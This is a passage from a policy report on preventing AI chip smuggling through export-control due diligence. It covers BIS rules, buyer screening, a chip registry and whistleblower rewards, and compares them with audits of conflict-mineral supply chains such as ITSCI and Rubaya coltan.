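BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, set out in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It reverses the burden of proof. A foundry must presume that a logic chip made with a 16-nanometre or more advanced process is a controlled AI chip, and needs a licence to export it unless it can overcome the presumption. It can do so in the following ways:

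- The designer is on a list of companies that BIS has approved. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple.
- The designer is "authorised", which means that it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, has no parent company in China or another listed country, and has agreed to supply information about itself.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved attests that the finished chip has too few transistors to count. BIS first approved 24 such companies.

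For each authorised designer, the foundry completes a customer vetting form and sends BIS a quarterly report of the products and quantities sold. BIS chose foundries for much the same reason that the OECD chose smelters. Few companies can make these chips, and they can help check the much larger number of designers and packagers.

The rule makes it harder for a forbidden company to have its own chip made under a false name, but does much less to stop it from buying another company's chip. Nvidia is an approved designer, so its processors can leave the foundry in full compliance and go to China a year later through a reseller. CSIS notes that chip exporters in general usually cannot see whether their customers pass the chips on.

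The rule is still in force. In April 2026, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approved status from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer can keep authorised status only if it has applied, and only for 180 days from its application. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's November 2026 rule then narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

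TSMC could previously test certain Chinese designs itself to see whether they fell below the limits. It has now halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC's new guidance also calls for closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, Europe or the United States. These checks address the weakness in the Huawei case more directly than counting transistors does.

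It is less clear how firmly BIS has enforced the rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House of Representatives called on the government to enforce it.

### What a serial-number registry would record

The OECD accepts a list of firms as a supply chain control for minerals, but such a list is too weak for chips because an inspector cannot use it to identify which machines to look for. Belfield proposes a registry of individual chips that records each change of custody, as do Al Ramiah and colleagues.

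The records that US law already requires are of limited use for tracking custody. Licence applications and export filings give BIS quantities and end users, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these documents show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds today. The general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. BIS requires such logs, along with a report every six months, only from data centres it has approved in advance under a special programme.

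Suppose a data centre in Malaysia received 700 servers over two years, then lawfully moved 100 to a sister site, sold 30 and scrapped 20. An inspector who counts 550 servers and has only the export filings cannot tell whether any of the other 150 are missing. If another 40 had gone to China, the operator could say they were scrapped, and the inspector could not check the claim.

A registry would solve this by tracking each chip. The designer would open an entry with the chip's serial number, model and performance, and the server builder would add the number of the machine that contains it. Each later holder would add its name and owners, the date of transfer, the licence or exemption it relied on and the installation address. The entry would also show the date and method of the last physical check, and would close only when the holder returned the chip or proved that it had been destroyed.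 A transfer should take effect only after both parties confirm it, so that a reseller cannot assign a chip to a company without that company's knowledge.

The serial number should come from the chip's electronics wherever possible, because labels are easy to change. In one prosecution that EconoTimes describes, a Houston warehouse allegedly removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods with a nonexistent brand.

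Deciding who should hold the registry is harder. The designer has the serial numbers and the technical means, but it has a commercial interest in finding no problems, and server builders will not want to show it all their customers. BIS has the legal authority and already keeps export filings confidential, but its technology is outdated, its budget is small for the task, and foreign operators may object to giving a US agency a running inventory. A reasonable arrangement would let each designer keep its own registry in a common format and give BIS and independent auditors the right to search all of them. BIS would have to create a system for accrediting these auditors, since none exists.

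Nvidia has part of such a system. Its Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia says it will require the tool for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool covers more than 100,000 data centre processors. For comparison, the Memphis cluster that xAI used to train its Grok 3 model contained 100,000. Even if it covered every neocloud, a location tool would be of little use for tracking chips in a reseller's warehouse, because they are not switched on.

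A registry also would not stop a seller and a buyer who agreed to lie. Avellar and Grunewald expect document checks alone to work only against people of low to moderate sophistication. The registry is mainly useful because it commits each holder to a precise statement that an inspector can test.

### Resale, inspection and return

The example clauses for chips already require customers to accept the seller's terms and pass them on. They give less detail on what a customer must do when it wants to sell a server or when the seller wants to inspect one. The following terms add that detail. They are also examples, and the time periods are negotiable.

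> The buyer will not sell, lease or hand over a registered server without our written consent. It will give us fifteen working days to check the new holder, and will remain responsible for the server until the new holder has signed these terms and confirmed the transfer in the registry. The buyer will let us, an independent auditor or BIS examine any registered server at its recorded address on two working days' notice, and we may choose the servers on arrival. We may also require the buyer to send us individual chips, identified by serial number, within ten working days. We will pay for shipping and send a replacement when each chip arrives.

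The duty to return chips on request is the least familiar. Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests as highly effective, although nobody yet uses them to verify compliance with export controls. An inspector in a noisy data centre may accept a convincing dummy, but the designer can test a returned chip in its own laboratory. The buyer should receive a replacement only after the old chip arrives, since otherwise a dishonest buyer could gain a new chip each time it failed to return an old one. Honest customers will dislike these requests because removing one chip can put an eight-chip server out of use for a while, so a seller should keep them few and unpredictable.

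Each company in the chain would use the terms differently. A designer would make them a condition of supply to server builders and distributors. Server builders are well placed to inspect chips because their technicians already visit customers for repairs. A distributor would have to get the end user's signature before releasing the goods, because a contract with the reseller alone gives it no right to enter the user's building.

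Liability rules give sellers a reason not to do all of this, because a seller's liability depends largely on what it knew. Grunewald reports that BIS has been reluctant to impose even civil penalties without evidence of knowledge. A company that inspects may discover a diversion and then know enough to make its next sale illegal, while a competitor that never inspects can plead ignorance. BIS's warning against self-blinding is supposed to prevent this, but BIS has to enforce it. BIS could also treat a seller more leniently when the seller's own inspection uncovered the diversion.

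### From grievances to whistleblowers

Miners and villagers can report problems through a grievance mechanism for minerals, but in the chip trade the useful witnesses are employees, such as a warehouse worker who changes labels, an accountant who sees an odd payment, or a technician who finds an empty rack. Many will work for a reseller or data centre rather than the company that runs the channel, so the channel should accept anonymous reports from outsiders, in the languages of the places where the chips go. Reports should go to the board or its committee, because a regional sales manager could be the subject of the report.

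Employees take a large risk when they report an employer, and a hotline offers them little in return. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers confidentiality, protection against retaliation, and between 10% and 30% of any penalty resulting from their information. BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, so a whistleblower who reported a $100 million shipment could in principle receive between $20 million and $60 million.

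The model is the reward programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, which had paid out more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025. Grunewald acknowledges that there is little research on its effect on law-breaking, though existing work suggests it has reduced fraud in financial reporting. He estimates that an insider who exposed the TSMC shipments halfway through could have received more than $150 million. That assumes an insider understood what was happening, which is uncertain if the intermediary deceived TSMC as well.

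Some of the objections have practical answers. To discourage false reports, the markets regulator makes whistleblowers swear that their information is true and bars people who file frivolous claims. It also rewards employees who first raised the matter inside their company, so that the programme does not draw reports away from internal channels. Funding is a tighter constraint. The bill would fund the programme from penalties, which came to only about $13 million in the median year since 1996, adjusted for inflation. BIS would also need staff to follow up the reports, and in mid-2025 it had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

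Small resellers are again the hardest problem, because a whistleblower receives a share of the penalty that BIS collects, and BIS may collect nothing from a small firm in Malaysia with no American assets. The programme would therefore work best against server builders, large distributors and foundries, but their employees may know little about a diversion further down the chain. Designers and distributors could partly fill this gap by paying their own rewards for information about missing chips. A fixed payment of, say, $100,000 would be small compared with the value of a diverted shipment, and a reseller's warehouse worker could receive it even if BIS never collected a fine.

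## Screening chip buyers and deciding whether to ship

A chip seller loses most of its leverage over the buyer when it ships, so it has to complete Step 2 (risk assessment) and Step 3 (response) before each delivery. Its staff collect facts about the buyer, trace the buyer's owners, compare the order with the buyer's business and facilities, and resolve any red flags, then decide whether to ship, pause or refuse the order.

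### How many chips get through

Current screening misses many smuggled chips. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip can count as two or more. The median would amount to about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

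The analysts made two estimates and combined them. For the first, they added up the alleged diversions in indictments and press investigations and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected diversions. For the second, they multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each was likely to sell. They ran simulations that repeatedly drew a random value for every uncertain quantity. The median was 530,000 for the first estimate and 700,000 for the second.

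The weakest estimate is the share of diversions that come to light. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, partly because investigators detect roughly that share of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, although a note puts the upper end at 60%. If all 300,000 chips alleged to have been diverted really were, the total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and three million at 10%.

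Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for about nine-tenths of the listed chips. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 processors the company reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may have gone somewhere other than China, and the simulations allow for the possibility that none of them went there.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. Epoch AI took much of its grey-market model from a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which put the 2024 figure at 140,000 chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the same study to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents. Customs data are a better check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports, according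 to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The lower end of the range therefore looks fairly well supported, but the upper end is closer to a guess. None of these figures includes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad.

### Which sales need a licence

A seller has to know whether an order needs a licence before it judges the buyer. As of December 2026, the licence requirement depends mainly on the destination and where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered.

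| Sale of a controlled AI chip | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| From the United States to a user in China or Macau, chip about as powerful as an H200 or less | Licence required; BIS decides case by case if the exporter meets its conditions |
| To China or Macau, more powerful chip or shipment from a third country | Licence required; BIS presumes refusal |
| To a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, at a site elsewhere | Licence required; BIS presumes refusal |
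| To Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required since 19 November, except for companies with US headquarters |
| To other countries that BIS groups as security or proliferation concerns | Licence required unless an exception applies |
| To most other countries, such as Japan | No licence for the destination alone, but the rules on owners and uses still apply |

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) extends the licence requirement to five more countries, citing an unacceptable risk of diversion there. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt only if the exporter reports the sales. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and will probably need to if smugglers start buying through countries the requirement doesn't cover. Morrison Foerster notes a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already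 in transit when the rule took effect.

The rule on headquarters is older. It dates from November 2023, and BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it still applied, according to the legal briefing *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). A seller in Tokyo therefore needs a licence to supply the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company, but not to supply a Japanese-owned firm in Japan.

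Since 15 January 2026, exporters have had a realistic chance of a licence to sell the H200 and similar chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the chip's total processing performance to be below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth to be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their own chips, and that the total computing power of that chip model sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received.

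An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee, must also test every shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory chooses a representative sample from a batch and measures the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. These tests should reveal a chip that is more powerful than the exporter declared, but they cannot identify who will use it, so an H200 bound for a military institute would pass even if the measurements were perfectly accurate.

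The rule relies on paperwork to check the buyer. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and KYC procedures, and list any intended remote users located or headquartered in China or six other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users. Most of this information has to come from the buyer. BIS promises routine checks of the relevant certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", which could mean a site visit or just a telephone call.

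### What to find out about the buyer

BIS's guidance of 13 May 2025 lists eleven red flags for AI chip sales. The table groups most of them by the question they help answer. The last column combines BIS's advice with other evidence a seller could reasonably request.

| Question | Red flags | Evidence that could resolve them |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the buyer? | A home address for a large order, almost no online presence, or premises shared with a restricted party | Business licence, company registry entry, visit to the premises |
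| Who owns it? | The buyer will not say where its parent company has its headquarters | Registry entries for each owner in turn |
| Why does it want the chips? | No such imports before October 2022, or a large increase since | Customer contracts, proof of funding, technical staff |
| Who will receive them? | The final recipient is a freight forwarder, bank or mail centre | Signed statement from the actual end user |
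| Where will they run? | No installation address, or a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space | Lease, electricity contract, letter from the data centre |

BIS also treats it as a red flag if a cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not Chinese companies, so screening a provider requires checking its customers too.

The red flags about past imports apply to nearly every buyer. Demand for AI chips has soared since late 2022, so most honest buyers have either started importing them since then or sharply increased their imports. xAI, for example, was founded in 2023, so it could not have bought a chip before October 2022. These flags are a reason to look into a buyer, but they do little to distinguish honest buyers from dishonest ones. An unexplained refusal to give an installation address is much stronger evidence, because a company that has ordered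 several hundred servers must know where it will install them.

To trace ownership, staff look up the buyer's shareholders, then those shareholders' shareholders, until they reach individuals or a widely held public company. Suppose a Malaysian buyer belongs to a Singapore holding company, and a Shanghai firm owns 70% of that holding company. Two registry searches would reveal the Chinese parent, which the buyer's address does not show. The November rule requires chip exporters to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China and the other embargoed countries, so they cannot stop at the first foreign shareholder.

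In September 2025 BIS also extended its restrictions on listed organisations to companies that are at least half owned by them, then suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links that decision to the truce between Washington and Beijing. The suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters rule already covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But it leaves a gap where a listed company has its headquarters elsewhere. For example, if a listed Singapore firm owned 60% of a Japanese one, the Japanese firm would not automatically face the same restrictions. A cautious seller would still refuse to sell to it unless someone could explain why the parent would not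 get the chips.

Specialised software can search company filings in many countries for such links. Avellar and Grunewald rate these enhanced KYC checks as moderately effective. They can screen a buyer before a sale but cannot show what the buyer does afterwards. Company registers record whoever the owners name, so a search may find only someone who holds the shares for somebody else.

Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to checking an order against the buyer's declared line of business. The check takes little effort, but any company can pass it by describing itself as an AI developer. Checking the order against the buyer's facilities is a harder test to pass. For example, 500 eight-chip servers that draw about ten kilowatts each need about five megawatts before cooling, so a site with a two-megawatt electricity connection cannot run them all. The electricity company can confirm the size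 of the connection, and it has no stake in the sale. This check could have helped in the Super Micro case, where prosecutors say the company that received the servers had no capacity to store or use so many.

BIS recommends additional scrutiny for data centres that can run more than ten megawatts of AI servers. Ten megawatts can power about 7,000 H200s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. But the November rule on remote access for Chinese companies applies starting at roughly 760 H200s, so a seller that looked closely only at sites above ten megawatts would miss many that matter under the newer rule.

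### What counts as knowledge

A seller does not have to be certain of a violation to have the "knowledge" that bars a sale. The Export Administration Regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS or a court can infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning the facts.

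Suppose a customer in Singapore orders 200 servers, and its engineer emails the sales team to ask for technical support in Shenzhen. The salesperson deletes the email and the company ships the servers. Nobody explicitly told the company that the servers were going to China, but it had a strong indication and ignored it. The company would be no better off if its sales director had told customers never to mention installation sites by email. BIS calls it self-blinding when a company blocks information that would normally reach it.

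Under BIS's general know-your-customer guidance, an exporter can usually rely on what a customer tells it, but it must resolve any red flags it finds before proceeding. For AI chips, though, the red flags about past imports are so broad that nearly all orders will have at least one. A seller should therefore expect to make some inquiries about almost every new buyer.

No regulation gives a percentage for "high probability", so lawyers can argue over whether a 40% chance of diversion is high enough. A company can avoid that argument by setting a policy of stopping shipments at a "reasonable risk", the lower standard that the OECD uses for armed groups. It would then stop well before it has knowledge in the legal sense.

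### What sellers could have seen in three US cases

The US Department of Justice charged two people in August 2025 over exports by ALX Solutions, a California company. Prosecutors said the company was founded in 2022, shortly after the chip controls began, and that it shipped to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. They also said that companies in Hong Kong and China paid ALX, rather than the firms it shipped to. A supplier could have looked up ALX's age in a public register. The recipients appeared in export records, which BIS can consult but a supplier normally cannot. The payments were visible mainly to ALX and its bank.

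In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people over exports that involved a Florida company called Janford Realtor and, by Epoch AI's count, 400 A100 chips. A supplier could have asked why an apparent estate agent wanted the chips, and prosecutors say the company had never taken part in a property deal. But one of the four defendants ran the Alabama firm that allegedly supplied them. If the allegation is true, a check by that firm would have been useless, and the company that sold it the chips would have had to ask who they were going to next.

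Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s that, according to the plea deal, probably reached China. The Justice Department said more than $50 million had come from China to fund the scheme. A supplier that saw only a payment from a Texas bank account would not have known where the money came from. But it could have asked how a small company was financing such a large purchase, and refused to ship without a convincing answer.

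These facts look more damning now than they would have at the time. Many honest companies are young, have misleading names or depend on foreign investors. Prosecutors also tend to catch people who leave visible traces, so these cases probably make diversion look easier to spot than it is. The cases together involve about 3,500 H100-equivalents, roughly 0.5% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

### False alarms and missed diversions

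A hypothetical seller has 1,000 orders, of which 20 are diversions. This 2% rate is plausible, given that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity in Epoch AI's median estimate. The seller's screen catches 70% of diversions and wrongly flags 5% of honest orders. It therefore flags 14 diversions and 49 of the 980 honest orders, and misses six diversions.

Now suppose diverters use front companies with tidy records, and the screen's catch rate falls to 30%. It still flags legitimate orders at the same rate.

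| | 70% catch rate | 30% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diversions flagged | 14 | 6 |
| Diversions missed | 6 | 14 |
| Honest orders flagged | 49 | 49 |
| Chance that a flagged order is a diversion | 22% | 11% |
| Chance that a cleared order is a diversion | 0.6% | 1.5% |

Even the better screen flags more honest orders than diversions. Honest orders outnumber diversions 49 to one, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more alarms than catching a large share of the diversions. A company that refused every flagged order would turn away 49 honest customers to stop 14 dishonest ones. Staff who got used to finding nothing wrong might start approving flagged orders without much thought.

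The last row of the table is more worrying because screening makes little difference when front companies are involved. An order has a 2% chance of being a diversion before screening and still has a 1.5% chance after passing. Its compliance file would nevertheless look excellent, with a business licence, an ownership chart and a signed certificate.

If the seller used a stricter screen that caught half of the front companies but flagged 15% of honest orders, it would stop ten diversions and raise 147 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much staff time each alarm takes to resolve. A request for an electricity contract takes a few minutes to send, whereas a visit to a data centre abroad can take a week. Staff should therefore start with quick requests and save visits for large orders and for buyers whose answers remain unconvincing. They need to consider order size separately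 because the table counts a diverted order for two servers the same as one for 2,000.

A refusal may also just send the buyer to another seller, so one careful company cannot protect the whole market. Suppose a diverter approaches five sellers in turn, and each has a 70% chance of catching the diverter. If the checks were independent, the chance that all five would succeed would be only 17%. The true figure is probably higher, because sellers who look at the same records will notice the same problems.

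### Ship, pause or refuse

A chip seller can apply the OECD's choice between continuing, suspending and ending trade to each order separately.

The seller should ship when it holds any licence it needs and has resolved every red flag with evidence that does not come only from the buyer. A young company, for example, might provide a lease that its landlord confirms and a funding agreement that its investor confirms. For a large first order, the seller can deliver a tenth of the servers and check that they are installed before sending the rest, which limits the loss if the screening was wrong.

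The seller should **pause** when a flag remains unresolved. During a pause, it ships nothing to the buyer or its affiliates, not even goods from earlier orders still in the warehouse. The seller tells the buyer what evidence it needs and sets a deadline. Thirty days, the period in the example clauses, is a reasonable starting point.

The seller should refuse the order if the buyer has lied about the end user or will not identify the installation site, or if the evidence still points to diversion at the deadline. A higher price or a new intermediary should not revive the order. If the buyer returns under another name, the staff who handled the first order should review the new one.

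None of these choices lets the seller keep shipping to a suspected diverter while it works on the problem. A refiner may keep buying from a mine while it tries to stop government soldiers from extorting money at the mine's roadblock, because delay does much less harm there. Suppose the soldiers take two dollars on each of 1,000 sacks a month. Over six months they collect $12,000, which is a real harm to the miners. But if the plan to stop them fails, the refiner can still stop buying, and the soldiers will no longer collect money on its purchases.

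If a suspected diverter buys 50 eight-chip servers a month, six months of continued trade would supply 2,400 chips, about three times the 760 H200s at which the November rule applies. And no miners would lose their income if the seller stopped, so the case belongs in the OECD's immediate-suspension tier.

A single red flag does not establish a reasonable risk of diversion. A company's founding date is weak evidence, even if BIS lists it as a red flag. The evidence is stronger when a new company also has an unknown owner and a freight forwarder as its final recipient, because an innocent explanation has to account for all three facts. The pause gives the buyer time to give one.

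### The cost to honest buyers

The case for pausing flagged orders rests partly on the seller's ability to reverse a pause. If the seller in the example ships all 63 flagged orders, it permanently loses control of the chips in the 14 that are diverted. If it pauses them all, 49 honest buyers have to wait. A company that planned to rent out 100 eight-chip servers at two dollars per chip per hour would lose about $540,000 in revenue during a two-week pause. A start-up with a few months of funding might not survive a longer delay, while a large cloud company could easily absorb it.

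The burden will also fall unevenly. New companies have fewer records, and firms in countries with poor public registers find it harder to prove who owns them. BIS tells sellers to look for suspicious differences between the English and other versions of a company's website, a check that an ordinary business could fail because of a bad translation. In Malaysia, a local firm now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can receive without one. Some of this follows from the law, but sellers can make it worse if they treat a Chinese surname or a Chinese-born founder as a red flag. The licence rules concern where a company and its owners are based, which can't be inferred from an employee's ancestry.

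Sellers can reduce the burden of screening without relaxing the test. A buyer could submit its ownership records and site documents before it orders, so the checks don't delay delivery. The seller could reuse the file for later orders and update it when the owners or the site change. The seller could also promise a decision within ten working days of receiving the evidence, and have someone who did not make the original decision review any refusal. It should explain what kind of proof it will accept, but not how its staff score each flag, since a dishonest buyer could use that to prepare a more convincing application.

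Honest buyers will still lose some orders they should have received. This is easier to justify when chip diversion is suspected than in the mineral trade, where an unnecessary suspension can cost people their only income. It is harder to justify when the seller pauses a sale and then just waits for the buyer to give up. A company that claims the right to stop a sale on suspicion should employ enough people to find out quickly whether the suspicion is correct.

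## What independent audits have detected in mineral supply chains

A chip seller's own screening will miss some buyers with well-prepared paperwork. Step 4 adds an outside auditor. Metal smelters have undergone such audits for more than a decade, and the results show what auditors tend to find when someone further up the supply chain is lying.

### What the auditor examines

Under the OECD guidance, the auditor of a tin, tantalum or tungsten smelter examines all of the smelter's due diligence, including its controls over incoming minerals, chain of custody records, risk assessments, responses to the risks it found and the information it gives customers. The auditor then decides whether it conforms to the guidance and recommends improvements.

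The auditor first reviews a sample of documents, such as payment records and supplier contracts, then visits the smelter and a sample of its suppliers, including international traders and exporters in the producing country. The auditor chooses these suppliers, and the smelter helps contact them. The OECD's list of places to visit does not include mines, and the auditor learns about them mainly from an "assessment team" that the companies themselves set up to find out who controls the mines and roads. The auditor meets this team and checks some of its evidence. The OECD also tells auditors to consult local officials, UN experts, peacekeepers and civil society groups.

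Auditors must be independent of the smelter and its suppliers. They may not own the smelter's shares, hold its debt, or have sold it any other service in the previous 24 months. The OECD recommends that the manufacturers who buy the metal help appoint the auditors through industry organisations. It also proposes an institution to accredit auditors, verify their work, publish their reports and follow up complaints. These rules reduce the risk that an auditor will favour the smelter, although an auditor may still want to be hired again, and they don't help an honest auditor detect false documents.

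Suppose a smelter buys from 20 exporters, three of which mix in ore from a rebel-held mine, and the auditor visits five. There is a 60% chance that the five include at least one of the three. If the auditor has a one in five chance of noticing something wrong at each dishonest exporter visited, the overall chance of detection is about 14%. Visiting all 20 exporters would raise it only to 49%, because bags with false labels look much the same as bags with true ones.

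A clean audit result does not certify that no armed group received money. A smelter can conform to the guidance if it asks its suppliers the right questions, gets plausible answers and acts on any warning signs, even if rebels taxed the ore before it was documented. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, the industry body that runs the main smelter audits, explains in *What is a risk-based approach when it comes to smelter audits?* that its auditors test whether a smelter's systems work as designed and do not certify the material. Likewise, under European Union law (*Article 6 Third-party audit obligations*), the auditor determines whether an importer's due diligence practices conform to the regulation.

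### Smelter audits and tagged bags

The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) approves audit firms and gives them a detailed standard to apply. Under its *Global Responsible Sourcing Due Diligence Standard for Mineral Supply Chains* (2021), auditors follow an international standard for auditing management systems and seek "reasonable assurance" that they have enough evidence. The smelter must record anomalies in deliveries and consider whether its supply is plausible. Under the RMI's *RMAP Tin and Tantalum Standard*, auditors assess how a smelter manages risk in practice only if the smelter's own review has raised a red flag. If a false origin raises no flag, auditors may therefore skip this demanding part of the audit.

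Most smelters are far from the mines, so RMI lets them use an "upstream mechanism", a scheme that monitors mines and local traders for them. The smelter must understand what the scheme leaves out, keep its records for five years and accept that it is still responsible for its own due diligence.

The best-known scheme of this kind is the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), which trade bodies for tin and tantalum set up in 2010. It provides numbered tags for bags of ore that supposedly have no link to conflict or human rights abuse. In Rwanda, officials of the government mining agency are supposed to attach the tags. ITSCI also logs incidents, such as missing tags, and can suspend its members. Its auditors check member companies against a confidential list of about 300 items, according to ITSCI's *Audit Reports of Upstream Companies*. ITSCI publishes the auditors' findings several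 months after the companies receive them.

As with paper certificates, a genuine tag can end up on the wrong ore. An auditor at the smelter could then trace every tag number back to its first entry without finding a discrepancy.

### High marks from the OECD and its evaluator

With support from Kumi Consulting, the OECD (2018) carried out a pilot assessment of five schemes: ITSCI, RMI's smelter programme, and three covering gold or jewellery. Under the OECD's *Methodology for the Alignment Assessment of Industry Programmes* (2018), evaluators give each scheme two ratings on every point, one for its written standards and one for how well it puts them into practice. They read documents, interview people and observe auditors on their visits. They do not judge whether each member company's due diligence is adequate, and the OECD warns companies not to treat a supplier's membership as proof that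 it is.

All five schemes were only partially aligned with the guidance, according to a summary in Altiorem's *Alignment assessment of industry programmes with the OECD Minerals Guidance*. Many looked only at a company's direct suppliers, and on-the-ground investigations in high-risk areas were often missing. Auditors concentrated on documents, seldom challenged managers and often lacked the knowledge to do so. RMI also lacked a robust way to evaluate other organisations' due diligence, which was a serious weakness because smelters in its programme relied on other organisations' tags.

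ITSCI did best on its written standards. ITSCI (2018) reported scores of 100% for standards and 80% for implementation. Global Witness, a campaign group that investigates the trade in natural resources, had advised on the assessment and warned companies not to rely on scheme membership in place of their own checks, because the OECD had found large gaps between written standards and what members did.

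A second assessment, Kumi Consulting's *OECD Alignment Assessment of ITSCI* (2023), was even more favorable. It concluded that the scheme's design and implementation were both "Fully Aligned" with the guidance. ITSCI (2023) reported scores of 100% for its standards and 88% for putting the five steps into practice. Global Witness had already published evidence that smuggled ore was entering the scheme on a large scale. These findings can both be right, because a scheme can have suitable rules and trained staff even if some of its tags end up on the wrong bags.

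### More tags than ore, 2021

Global Witness spent six months of 2021 on fieldwork in two eastern provinces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its investigators interviewed more than 90 people and reviewed video taken by Congolese researchers, according to Mongabay's *Scheme to stop conflict minerals fails to end child labor in DRC* (2022). At one location, up to 90% of the minerals that entered ITSCI in the first quarter of 2021 did not come from mines that had passed a security and human rights inspection. The investigators documented similar problems at ten other locations.

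Global Witness' *The ITSCI laundromat* reports that officials near Lubuhu tagged about 15 times as much tin ore in one quarter as the area's two approved mines had produced. If the production figure is right, at least 14 of every 15 tonnes came from somewhere else. One trader admitted that he had declared ore as the output of a mine that everyone knew had been idle for a year.

ITSCI knew about some of these problems because its own consultant had earlier reported that militias were involved in the trade and that ITSCI agents were complicit. Global Witness says ITSCI left both points out of its public incident reports, so a smelter or auditor who relied on those reports would not have learned about them. In 2018, UN investigators again found traders laundering ore from mines controlled by a militia and the Congolese army.

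ITSCI replied that Global Witness's investigation lacked balance and evidence (Mining Weekly, *ITSCI says Global Witness report lacks balance, evidence*). Part of the dispute was about which mines count as approved. ITSCI accepts ore from some mines that it has evaluated itself. Global Witness answered in *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022) that Congolese law leaves such evaluations to official inspectors, independent auditors or teams drawn from several organisations. It also acknowledged that the yearly inspections the law requires usually don't happen.

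The 90% figure includes ore from mines that nobody had properly inspected as well as ore from mines under militia control, so it does not estimate how much money reached armed groups. Global Witness says only that a significant portion of the ore had links to conflict and abuse. The trader's admission is harder to dispute because an idle mine produces no ore, whichever definition is used.

### Coltan from Rubaya, 2024 to 2026

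The mines around Rubaya, in the Congolese province of North Kivu, produce about 15% of the world's tantalum, in an ore called coltan. Manufacturers use tantalum in capacitors for phones, computers and cars. M23, an armed group backed by Rwanda's army, captured the mines in April 2024. Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next, and draws partly on the UN Group of Experts, which investigates the conflict for the Security Council.

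The UN experts estimated that M23 earned $800,000 a month by taxing the production and trade of coltan. They also estimated that smugglers took more than 120 tonnes a month to Rwanda between May and October 2024, and called this the region's largest contamination of mineral supply chains in a decade. Traders told Global Witness that M23 charged them $4 a kilo. At that rate, 120 tonnes would bring in $480,000, so the UN figure presumably includes taxes on miners or a period when rates were higher. At either figure, Annex II requires buyers to stop buying immediately because the taxes support an armed group.

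Four traders who sold Rubaya coltan to ITSCI members told Global Witness that the coltan received ITSCI tags. One said the exporting company came and tagged the bags. Another said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities, who brought as many tags as he needed, and a third said he collected his in a Congolese border town.

Other evidence supports the smugglers' accounts, which are not ideal evidence on their own. Rwanda's coltan exports grew more than two and a half times between 2021 and 2025. Coltan's share of the ore that ITSCI tagged in Rwanda rose from 21% in 2020 to 31% in 2024. Global Witness saw a laboratory result for a sample with more than 41% tantalum, although Rwandan coltan usually has a much lower grade.

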